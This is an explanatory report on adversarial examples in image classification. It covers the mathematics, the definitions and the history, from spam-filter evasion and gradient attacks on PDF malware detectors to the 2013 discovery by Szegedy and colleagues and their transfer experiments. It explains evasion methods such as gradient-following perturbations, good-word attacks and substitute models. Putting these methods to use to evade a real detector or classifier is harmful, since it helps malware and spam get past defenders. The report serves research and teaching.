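# Adversarial examples in image classification: how they were discovered, how the field developed, and how the public came to understand them

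## What is an adversarial example?

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the input is a photograph altered so slightly that a person sees no change, but a program that correctly named the object in the original names a different one in the altered copy. Researchers have built adversarial examples for systems that transcribe speech, classify text and detect malicious software, but the usual test case is the image classifier. This is a program that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck".

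Security specialists use the term "evasion attack" for misleading a trained model with a crafted input. They call an attack during training "poisoning", for instance when someone tampers with the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes the two by the stage at which the attack takes place.

### From pixels to a label

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A colour picture 800 pixels wide and 600 high has three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue, or 1.44 million numbers in all. Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026) remark in *Lecture 2* of Stanford University's computer-vision course that there is no obvious way to write rules that turn such a list into the word "cat". Programmers therefore collect images with known labels and have a training procedure adjust the program until its answers fit the labels.

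The simplest program of this sort is a linear classifier. For each label, it multiplies every input number by a weight stored for that label, adds up the products and adds a constant to get a score. Li and colleagues give an example with a four-pixel picture whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0 and the constant is 1.1, which gives a cat score of −96.8. The dog score is 437.9, the highest of any label, so the classifier returns "dog".

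Raw scores can take any value, and most classifiers convert them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. The usual formula, softmax, raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. In another example from the lecture, the scores 3.2, 5.1 and −1.7 become 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. The largest of these numbers is the classifier's confidence in the label it returns. The picture shows a cat, but the number for "cat" is 0.13, so the classifier has a confidence of 0.87 in a wrong label. This can happen because softmax gives any set of scores the form of probabilities, even when the highest score belongs to the wrong label.

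Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the number that the correct label received. In this example the loss is −log 0.13, or about 2.04, while a perfect answer would give 0. The training procedure then computes the gradient, a list with one number for each weight, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. It moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times over the whole collection of images. Deep neural networks learn in the same way, although they chain together many linear steps with simple non-linear operations in between, and can have many millions of weights.

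The software that trains a classifier can also produce adversarial examples without modification. Andrej Karpathy's *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* (2015) explains how with a picture of a banana. During training, the picture stays fixed and the weights change. Suppose the gradient of the banana score with respect to one weight is −3.0. Raising that weight by 0.0001 would lower the score by about 0.0003, so the training procedure lowers the weight. An attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how the score of another label, say "cat", would change if each pixel changed slightly. The attacker then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the cat score, once or several times. *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), a post by the AI company OpenAI, describes the procedure as giving a picture of an airplane a small push in the direction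 that makes "cat" more probable.

### Ten numbers by hand

Karpathy also gives an example small enough to check by hand. The input has ten numbers instead of a million, and the classifier has two classes, 0 and 1. It multiplies each input number by its weight, adds the ten products to get a score s, and converts s to a probability of class 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A score of 0 gives a probability of one half, and any positive score means class 1.

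| Position | Input | Weight | Product | Changed input | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 2nd | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4th | −2 | −1 | 2 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| 5th | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6th | 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| 7th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 8th | −4 | 1 | −4 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| 9th | 5 | −1 | −5 | 4.5 | −4.5 |
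| 10th | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Sum | | | −3 | | 2 |

The original score is −3, which gives class 1 a probability of about 0.05, so the classifier returns class 0 with a confidence of about 0.95. To raise the score, an attacker needs to know only the sign of each weight, and can then increase the inputs with positive weights and decrease those with negative weights. (For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the inputs is the list of weights.) Changing each input by 0.5 in this way adds 0.5 to each of the ten products, which raises the score from −3 to 2. The probability of class 1 is now about 0.88, so the classifier returns class 1.

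A shift of 0.5 is noticeable when the inputs are between 1 and 5 in size. But the effect on the score grows with the number of inputs. With ten thousand inputs and weights of the same size, shifting each input by 0.0005 would add the same 5 points.

Karpathy tried this on real photographs. He shrank 1.2 million pictures from ImageNet, a labelled collection with a thousand categories, to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a linear classifier on them. To push a picture toward "goldfish", he added a fraction of the classifier's goldfish weights to it. For one version of the classifier, the altered pictures were virtually indistinguishable from the originals, and the classifier gave wrong labels with 100 percent confidence. That version labelled only 2.8 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, so the experiment shows how the mechanism works but is weak evidence about good classifiers.

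### Size, aim and access

Researchers call the pixel-by-pixel change added to an image a perturbation and measure its size with a norm. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the ten-number example, the L-infinity norm is 0.5 and the L2 norm is the square root of 2.5, about 1.58. Carlini and Wagner (2016) used both norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, along with L0, the number of pixels changed.

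Once a norm is chosen, an attack can be written as an optimization problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation, by the L2 norm, that would give an image a chosen wrong label. Finding the exact minimum is hard for a deep network, as *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) notes, and many researchers instead fix a limit and look for the most damaging perturbation within it. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) gives the usual form. Let x be the image, y its true label, f the classifier, δ the perturbation and ε the limit. The attacker searches for a δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that maximizes the loss, and succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. A typical limit is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, which lets each colour value change by up to 8 on a scale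 from 0 to 255.

No norm measures similarity as people judge it, and Carlini and Wagner acknowledge this about the three they use. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel looks like a subtle change, but it is large by all three norms. Ian Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared norms on small pictures of handwritten digits. By the L2 norm, the closest pair of different digits, a 4 and a 9, were 2.83 apart, while a 4 with random noise added was farther from its original, at 4.8, even though it was still plainly a 4. The L-infinity norm sensibly placed the noisy copy closer to its original, at 0.3, than any two different digits were to each other, at 0.76 or more, because it prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole change in a few pixels to erase or draw a stroke.

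Attacks can also be untargeted or targeted. An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier returns any label except "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier returns one particular wrong label, such as "dog". Getting past a face-recognition lock requires a targeted attack, because the system has to mistake the intruder for someone with access.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the model's answers to the images sent to it. Goodfellow complains that authors use "black box" inconsistently, with some allowing the attacker to see confidences and others only labels, or nothing at all. Researchers study white-box attacks, which assume an unusually well-informed attacker, mainly as a worst case.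 An attacker who can't see inside the target model can also use white-box methods, because an adversarial example made for one model tends to fool others, a property called transfer. The attacker can train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and try the result on the target.

### A narrow and a wide definition

Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues used it for an image that a network had classified correctly but misclassified after an imperceptibly small change. Goodfellow, who worked on that paper and says he coined the term, used a broader definition in 2017. In the OpenAI post, he, Nicolas Papernot and others defined adversarial examples as inputs that attackers have "intentionally designed to cause" a mistake by the model. This definition doesn't require a starting image, a small change, or a successful attack.

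Goodfellow gave his reasons in 2018, while granting that the field had no standard definition. He argued that the term's usage had changed, and gave the example of a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag. A state-of-the-art vision model gave it one tag, "material", but his family could tell that it was fruit, and their best guess was apple. He had not altered a pixel, but he had deliberately looked for a setting that would fool the model, which is enough under his definition. Under the same definition, if someone had taken the photograph without that purpose, the model's mistake would be an ordinary error. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, including Goodfellow, accept this in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). They consider it important that an adversary supplied the input, which need not be special in itself.

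He also objected to using human perception as the standard. People misread pictures and fall for optical illusions, and ideally a classifier would be harder to fool than a person, so he thought a "mistake" should be judged against the correct answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) add in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if adversarial examples were defined as inputs on which a model disagrees with human judgment, nobody could make one for humans. Requiring the change to be imperceptible would also rule them out, since a change that alters a person's answer has altered what the person perceives. They draw a comparison with a program that decides whether a number is prime, a question whose right answer doesn't depend on what people say.

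Pictures have no such arbiter. An altered photograph probably no longer corresponds to any real scene, and its true label is hard to determine. Elsayed and colleagues assume that their changes are small enough for the original label still to hold. In experiments, then, even the wide definition tends to rely on small changes.

The formal definitions have the same problem. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions that researchers use. Each requires the classifier's label for the altered image to differ from a different reference label: the classifier's label for the original ("prediction change"), the true label of the altered image ("error region"), or the true label of the original ("corrupted instance"). Suppose an attacker repaints a cat so that everyone now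 sees a dog, and the classifier's label changes from "cat" to "dog". The classifier is right both times, but only the error-region condition excludes this case. When the changes are small, the true label almost never changes, and if the classifier is also accurate, the three conditions are nearly equivalent.

Goodfellow's remaining reason is that if an input counted as an adversarial example only after it had misled the model, every model would have a 100 percent error rate on adversarial examples. That figure would be useless for comparing defences. NIST's glossary nevertheless defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that causes misclassification or misbehaviour. The meaning of a success rate in this literature therefore depends on whether it includes failed attempts.

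Gilmer and colleagues argue for the wide sense on security grounds. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to make a change that no one could detect, and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally must get past an automatic copyright check, but the viewers will put up with odd cropping. A spammer composes an image from scratch and has no original to stay close to. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over without knowing anything about machine learning. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety may help an attacker stay undetected for longer, but they argue that an attack seldom needs it to succeed.

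The narrow sense survives because it is measurable. If an experimenter allows any input, someone has to decide the correct label for each one, and human labelling is slow and expensive. A picture that stays within a small distance of one with a known label keeps that label, so nobody has to label it again. Goodfellow himself calls the resulting contest the fruit fly of the field, useful for basic research but of little relevance to most practical purposes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, see slightly more value in it. They argue that resistance to small perturbations was necessary for robustness, though not sufficient, and that it let researchers compare methods numerically. They find that clarity lacking in work on language models, where attackers may submit any text and people can disagree about what counts as a successful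 attack.

Both senses remain in use. The two 2026 technical papers, on scans and on auditing, start from small changes. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, refers to inputs "designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", which is close to Goodfellow's wording. The rest of this report uses the wide sense when discussing spam, unrecognisable images, printed patches and stickers, and attacks outside research. It uses the narrow sense when discussing the 2013 discovery, why small changes work, and the defences that researchers tested against perturbations of limited size.

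## Who first misled a learning system on purpose?

Spammers were probably the first people to mislead a learning system on purpose. In the early 2000s, programmers began to write mail filters that learn from examples which words are typical of spam. John Graham-Cumming observed in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed these filters, including his own, POPFile, and had started to respond. Later that year, the programmer Paul Graham described two of their tricks in *So Far, So Good*, inserting random dictionary words into messages and attaching long passages from books and news reports. He thought neither trick worked very well, since a word chosen at random is about as likely to occur in spam as in ordinary mail.

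### Adding good words

Many of these filters used a method called naive Bayes. The filter counts how often each word occurs in known spam and in known legitimate mail, then gives the word a weight equal to the logarithm of P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate). The weight is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. To score a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words, along with a constant for how common spam is overall, and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a linear classifier, with words in place of pixels. A spammer who can't leave out the sales pitch can still add words with negative weights until the total falls below the threshold. Those words are hard to identify because the weights depend on mail the spammer has never seen.

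At the MIT Spam Conference on 16 January 2004, Graham-Cumming presented an automatic way to find words that would get spam past a learning filter. According to *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006), he first added random words to a short spam message, and the filter let through only 0.04 percent of the altered copies. He then sent 10,000 spams with random words to a single user. Each contained a web bug, a remote image that notifies the sender when someone opens the message. He used this feedback to train a second learning filter, which picked out a small set of words that would get a spam past the first.

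The attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images, and sending 10,000 messages is a lot of effort for one inbox. In a mailing-list post, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) reported an easier version. He collected the uncommon words that appeared near his e-mail address on the web, and his filter associated about 40 percent of them only with legitimate mail. This worked less well than the feedback attack, but he considered it practical.

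Later in 2004, Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tested added words against two other filters, using 1,000 variations of one short spam for each setting. A filter called CRM114 caught every message. SpamBayes accepted 943 of the 1,000 as legitimate when they contained 100 common English words, and all of them when they contained 200. Adding 200 random dictionary words to each message got 269 through SpamBayes, which contradicted Graham-Cumming's result. Wittel and Wu suggested that the filters' training mail or scoring methods might explain the difference. Graham-Cumming also mentions the criticism that their test messages had very little header information, which most filters rely on heavily.

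### A game with costs

In August 2004, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled the contest in *Adversarial Classification* as a mathematical game between a classifier and an adversary, each with its own costs and gains. Suppose a spam message scores above the filter's threshold. Each change the spammer could make lowers the score by a certain amount and has a cost, for instance because the altered message sells less of the product. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

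Dalvi and colleagues used the term "minimum cost camouflage" for the nearest message, measured by cost, that the filter accepts. Szegedy and colleagues posed much the same problem for images in 2013, with the L2 norm in place of the spammer's costs. For the spam filter, finding the exact answer is a version of the knapsack problem, which is hard in general, but rounding the scores makes a good approximation feasible. Dalvi and colleagues then computed the filter that would do best against a spammer who disguises messages this way. In their spam experiments, it could greatly outperform a filter trained in the ordinary way. They mostly studied one move by each side, because computing a stable solution to the full game between spammer and filter was intractable. They also assumed that each player knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter completely.

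In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of a classifier, and gave efficient methods for learning enough about a linear one to attack it. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, published the same year, they trained two filters on half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One used naive Bayes, and the other used maximum entropy, which also adds up word weights but chooses them differently. They set both thresholds so that the filters wrongly blocked 10 percent of legitimate mail, then measured how many words a spammer would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

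Random dictionary words only made the messages look more like spam. Common English words helped, but a spammer needed at least 845 of them. Words frequent in ordinary texts but rare in spam worked much better. With the best lists of such words, 112 were enough against a naive Bayes filter and 149 against a maximum entropy filter. Anyone could compile these lists from public collections of text.

A spammer who could send test messages to the filter needed to add only about 30 words to get spam through. The spammer starts with one message that the filter accepts and one that it blocks, then changes the accepted message one word at a time until the filter blocks it. This yields two nearly identical messages on either side of the threshold. The spammer can then test any other word by adding it to the barely blocked message. The word is good if the filter now accepts the message. The more accurate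 filter, maximum entropy, was not clearly safer. It missed 31 percent less spam than naive Bayes, but its most extreme negative weight alone supplied 63 percent of the reduction in spam score that a typical blocked spam needed, against 13 percent for naive Bayes. Frequent retraining helped in preliminary tests.

### Fingerprints, pictures and a taxonomy

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, cites work even earlier than the spam attacks. Matsumoto and colleagues made artificial fingerprints from plastic-like materials and used them to mislead fingerprint recognition systems. These fakes fit the wide definition of an adversarial example if the system is a learned one. But a fake finger works by copying a real one, so it reveals little about the mistakes peculiar to learned classifiers.

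In 2005, spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where filters that checked only text could not detect it. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam images and by extracting the text with character-recognition software. Spammers then covered the images with random noise that people could read through but the software could not. Biggio and Roli note that the result looked like the distorted text that websites use to keep out spammers' programs. Spammers were already altering images to mislead a machine while keeping them legible to people, but the noise was plainly visible and random, not computed from the workings of a classifier.

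In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning could be secure, and classified the possible attacks. They distinguished "causative" from "exploratory" attacks, which researchers now more commonly call poisoning and evasion. They also separated attacks that let something harmful through from attacks that make the system unusable, for example by causing a filter to block legitimate mail. They called an attack "targeted" if the attacker wants errors on particular inputs, whereas later papers use the word for attacks that aim for a particular wrong label.

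### Following the gradient

By 2010, researchers knew that linear classifiers were easy to evade, and more of them were starting to think that nonlinear ones might resist. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov appeared to confirm this in 2013, when their most aggressive attack got only 0.025 percent of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. They suspected that the detector's complicated transformation of its inputs was too hard to invert. Biggio and Roli recall that this result made them wonder what would happen if someone designed the attack for a nonlinear classifier. An attacker could use the gradient of the classifier's score to find the direction in which to change each input, without inverting the transformation.

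Šrndić and Laskov joined them in testing the idea. Biggio, Corona and colleagues published the results in 2013 as *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, and a free copy followed in 2017. The classifier gives each input x a score g(x), which is positive for malicious inputs and negative for legitimate ones. The attacker starts from a malicious input x⁰ and looks for the lowest-scoring x within a set distance of it, d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max. A score just below zero would evade detection, but the defender could then catch the input by shifting the threshold slightly, so Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as the distance limit allowed.

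The attack follows the gradient in small steps, as attacks on linear classifiers do, until the score stops falling. If a step takes the input farther from the original than d_max, the maximum allowed distance, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The gradient of a linear classifier has the same direction everywhere, so the attacker only has to recompute it at each step when the classifier is nonlinear.

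This procedure can get stuck where the score is flat. It can also wander into regions with no training examples, where the score is an unreliable guide. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a second term and minimized

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h).

The sum runs over n known legitimate samples xᵢ. The function k is largest when x coincides with a sample and shrinks with distance at a rate set by h. The new term favors inputs that resemble legitimate ones, and λ sets its weight. With λ = 0, the attack follows only the score. A larger λ usually means more changes to the input, but it can help the attack continue when it gets stuck.

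An attacker who doesn't know the classifier's weights or training data can't compute g, and has to attack a substitute classifier instead. Biggio and colleagues assumed that such an attacker still knows the type of classifier and which features it uses, and can collect samples similar to the training data and have the target classifier label them.

### A 3, a 7 and some PDF files

They first illustrated the method on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained a support vector machine, which separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin, to tell 3s from 7s using 100 samples. The attack then altered an image of a 3 in steps of 10 grey levels, up to a total of 5,000, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white. With λ = 0, the classifier reliably labelled the altered 3 as a 7, although it bore only a weak resemblance to one. With λ = 10, the image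 became a visible mixture of the two digits.

Biggio and Roli later described these digits as the first adversarial examples of their kind against nonlinear learning algorithms. But according to the 2013 paper, this test used a linear support vector machine. The evidence about nonlinear classifiers comes from the PDF experiment.

For that experiment, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, half for training and half for testing. The classifiers' only input was how often each of about 100 keywords occurred in a file's internal structure. Removing a keyword can corrupt a file, but adding one is easy, so the attack could only raise the counts, by at most 50 in total. The classifiers' thresholds allowed them to mislabel 0.5 percent of harmless files as malicious.

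Adding five to ten keywords was enough to evade the linear support vector machine almost every time. In most cases the attack repeated one keyword, /Linearized, which had the largest useful weight. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was somewhat harder to evade. Small neural networks with one hidden layer seemed much more robust at first, because their scores were nearly flat for many malicious files, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Adding the resemblance term, with λ = 500, gave it a direction and made it far more effective. Many later defences also appeared secure because they left attacks without a useful gradient.

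An attack using a substitute trained on only 100 files worked almost as well as one with full knowledge of the target. The test made the attack easier in one respect, because those files came from the same collection as the target's training data. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

### Two discoveries in 2013

Biggio and Roli wrote their history partly to correct what they call a misconception, that the study of attacks on machine learning began in 2014, when the work on deep networks became widely known. They rightly date it to the spam papers of 2004, and point to a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Goodfellow, who worked on the deep-network paper, suggests that most researchers had taken little interest because, before about 2013, classifiers made so many mistakes on ordinary inputs that a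 mistake on a contrived one surprised nobody.

Who first used gradient attacks on neural networks is a narrower question, and the two sides largely agree on it. Goodfellow calls the discoveries concurrent. He notes that the paper by Biggio and colleagues came out earlier in 2013 and the one by Szegedy and colleagues late that year, but he has an e-mail from 2012 that mentions Szegedy's work. Biggio and Roli also speak of a parallel discovery. They had set out to evade security software, while Szegedy's group wanted to understand what deep networks learn.

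That difference shaped what each group found. Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker can evade a nonlinear classifier by following its gradient, or even the gradient of a substitute classifier. They had no reason to keep the changes invisible, because a malicious file only has to keep working. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would cause an error, and found that accurate image networks failed after changes that people could barely see. Biggio and Roli argue that the smallest change is the wrong test of security, since a real attacker would use all the freedom available. The now-standard test, which sets a fixed limit on the size of the change, is closer to Biggio's formulation than to Szegedy's.

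Biggio and Roli say they ran the first experiment that showed transfer, while Goodfellow credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing it. Biggio and Roli's experiment was published first, but it covered a limited case. Their substitute was the same type of classifier as the target, and they had trained it to imitate the target's answers. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer between image networks that had not been trained to imitate one another.

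## How was the weakness found in deep neural networks?

Christian Szegedy, a researcher at Google, says he discovered in 2011 that tiny changes to a picture could mislead a deep neural network. He did not publish the finding for about two years. In an undated interview with Scale AI, a company that labels training data, he called this "a stupid story" and said he had been too lazy to write it up. He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks" but never wrote it.

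Wojciech Zaremba of New York University then proposed a joint paper collecting several odd findings about neural networks. Szegedy recalls that other contributors gradually dropped out, some because their results did not seem interesting enough. That left a paper mostly about adversarial examples, under a title meant for a mixed collection. Szegedy said that if he had known, he would have written it alone or with Zaremba and called it "Adversarial Examples". He and six colleagues posted the first version online on 21 December 2013. They titled the section on the new attack "Blind Spots in Neural Networks".

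The 2011 date rests on Szegedy's memory. The 2012 e-mail that Goodfellow mentions came from Yoshua Bengio, who led the research group in Montreal where Goodfellow was a doctoral student. The e-mail shows that the finding was circulating well before publication, but not when Szegedy made it. Popular Science's *Fooling the machine* gives a more flattering reason for the delay, that the Google team wanted to make sure the effect was not an anomaly. Both reasons could be true, but the magazine doesn't name the source for its version, while Szegedy was describing his own conduct and had little to gain from calling himself lazy.

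Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. The term was not yet fixed, and in the closing discussion the seven authors call the same images "adversarial negatives".

Szegedy doesn't appear to have described in print what he was trying to do when he first noticed the effect. The closest account is second-hand, from *What are adversarial examples?* (Chadha, 2020), which summarises Goodfellow's lecture *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, given at Stanford University on 30 May 2017. In this account, Szegedy had a network that classified images very well and wanted to understand how it worked. He followed the gradient to change a picture of one object, step by step, until the network classified it as another. The result could have shown him what the network associated with the new label, but the picture changed so little that anyone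 comparing the two versions would have suspected a bug in the program. The story fits the published paper, which introduces the attack as a way of inspecting what a network has learned, not as a security problem.

### Why anyone was surprised

By about 2013, programs had matched people on several standard tests, including recognising objects and faces, so a failure on an easy picture was surprising. A few years earlier, such a failure would have attracted little notice because classifiers still made many ordinary mistakes.

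Goodfellow warns against reading too much into this. People are not very good at some parts of the tests. One of the thousand ImageNet categories, for instance, is the dhole, an Asian wild dog that few people could name. The test pictures also come from the same source as the training pictures, and both tend to be clear views of their subject. A program can therefore do well on the test and still fail on an unusual photograph, such as Goodfellow's apple in a mesh bag. Szegedy's images were different because each was a near-copy of an ordinary picture that the network had classified correctly.

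The result also contradicted an assumption about how deep networks generalize. Some researchers had argued that a network's many layers help it give the right label to images far from any training example, such as the same object seen from a new angle, where almost every pixel value is different. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this argument depends on the network also labeling images close to its training examples correctly. If an image shows a car, every image within some small distance of it should also get the label "car". Their main result was that deep networks don't have this property.

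### Searching for the smallest change

Szegedy and colleagues wrote their search for the smallest perturbation as a formula. Let x be an image with m pixel values, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, let f be the classifier, and let l be the label that the attacker wants. The task is to find the perturbation δ that

minimizes ‖δ‖₂, subject to f(x + δ) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

The first condition requires the classifier to return the chosen label. The second keeps every pixel value within the permitted range, so the result is still an image.

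One reason this problem is hard for a deep network is that the label switches abruptly from one value to another, so the first condition gives no hint about which direction to move in. The loss, by contrast, changes smoothly and falls as the classifier becomes more confident in l. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty and minimized

c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, l), subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]^m.

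The number c determines how heavily the method penalizes changes to the image. A very large c leaves the image almost unchanged, so the label stays the same, while a very small c changes the label but may produce a larger perturbation than necessary. Szegedy and colleagues tried different values of c to find a small perturbation that still produced the label l.

For each value of c, they used L-BFGS, a standard optimization method, in a version that keeps each pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS follows the gradient, as Biggio and colleagues' attack on PDF detectors did, but also uses the gradients from its most recent steps to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it choose better steps.

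This procedure would find the smallest perturbation if the loss had a single valley, but a neural network's loss has many, so the procedure can stop in one that isn't the lowest. The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues report are therefore upper limits, since smaller perturbations may also have changed the label.

### Ostriches and handwritten digits

The best-known results are for AlexNet, the deep network that won the ImageNet recognition contest in 2012. Szegedy and colleagues took pictures that it labelled correctly and searched for perturbations that would make it answer "ostrich". They printed each original and its altered copy, which look the same, and between them showed the perturbation, magnified ten times so that readers could see it. They said they had picked the examples at random. Popular Science later reproduced two of the pairs, a school bus and a building.

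To measure the size of a perturbation, they squared the change to each pixel value, averaged the squares and took the square root. This is the L2 norm divided by the square root of the number of values, so it can be used to compare perturbations in images of different sizes. Over 64 AlexNet examples, the average size was about 0.0065. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, that is a typical change of less than 2 per pixel value.

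They also attacked a much larger network, with about a billion adjustable weights, which had learned from some 10 million unlabelled YouTube images. They trained a simple classifier on top of it to tell whether a picture contained a car. Small perturbations made it miss cars that it had recognised. They report that, for every network they studied, they always managed to find a very similar image that the network mislabelled, whichever image they started from.

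Most of the measurements come from much simpler networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. Perturbations averaging about 0.06 in size reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0 percent. For comparison, Szegedy and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 1, about sixteen times as large. People could hardly read the digits, but the classifier still labelled 51 percent of them correctly. The size of a perturbation therefore matters much less than its direction. A random change pushes some pixels towards the wrong label and others away from it, and most of these effects cancel out.

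The digits are weaker evidence than the photographs that the change has to be invisible. A size of 0.06 over 784 pixels corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.7. In Goodfellow's later comparison of MNIST images, the closest pair of different digits were 2.83 apart, so these perturbations covered more than half that distance. Szegedy and colleagues may have been unsure which word to use, since they called the perturbation "imperceptible" in the online listing's summary but "hardly perceptible" in the revised text of the paper.

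### The same mistakes in other networks

An obvious suspicion was that each network had its own accidental flaws, left over from the random numbers that training starts with. If so, an image made to fool one network would not fool another.

Szegedy and colleagues tested this with six classifiers trained on the MNIST digits. Three were linear, two were networks with two hidden layers, and one used features that an earlier stage had learned without labels. For each classifier, they altered the training images until it misclassified all of them, then ran the other five on the altered images.

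Of the two networks with hidden layers, one had 100 units in each hidden layer and the other had 200. Both labelled all the original training images correctly. The smaller network mislabelled 20.3 percent of the images made to fool the larger one, and the larger network mislabelled 6.6 percent of the images made to fool the smaller one. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which is larger than either set of perturbations, caused no errors in either network. Most of the altered images fooled only the network they were made for, but far more fooled both than chance would explain.

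Szegedy and colleagues found that making linear classifiers harder to fool could also make them less accurate on ordinary images. They trained the classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that discourages large weights. With the mildest penalty, the average perturbation needed to fool the classifier was 0.062, and it got 7.4 percent of ordinary test digits wrong. With the harshest, the average perturbation needed rose to 0.14, but the error on ordinary digits rose to 20 percent.

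All six classifiers had learned from the same images, so the shared mistakes might still have come from quirks of those images. In a second test, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two halves. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. All three misclassified about 2 percent of the unaltered test images. The table gives their error rates on altered test images.

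| Images altered to fool | Average size | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| B | 0.059 | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| C | 0.058 | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| A, enlarged | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| B, enlarged | 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| C, enlarged | 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
| None (random noise) | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

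The images made for A misled C in 5.9 percent of cases, compared with 2.4 percent for random noise of about the same size. The effect was small, but A and C had no training images in common. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the same perturbations to 0.1, C's error rate rose to 43 percent, while random noise of that size still caused almost no additional errors. Images made for A also misled B more often than they misled C, even though C had the same design as A and B had only been trained on the same images.

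The enlarged perturbations had an L2 norm of about 2.8, roughly the distance between the closest pair of different digits in Goodfellow's comparison. The high transfer rates therefore came from changes that people could plainly see, while the rates for the smallest changes were mostly modest. Szegedy and colleagues similarly say that the examples remain hard for a network trained on other data but become considerably less effective. They had no transfer figures for AlexNet or any other network that classified photographs.

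### Rare but everywhere

The findings were puzzling because a network that labels new pictures correctly has apparently learned something general, yet it mislabels an almost identical version of each of those pictures. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in "pockets" that are extremely improbable but densely scattered, much like the rational numbers, which are those that can be written as fractions. There is a fraction as close as one likes to any point on the number line, but a point chosen at random will practically never be one. In the same way, every test picture could have an adversarial example nearby, even if an ordinary collection of pictures never contained any. Szegedy and colleagues said they did not know how often such examples occur.

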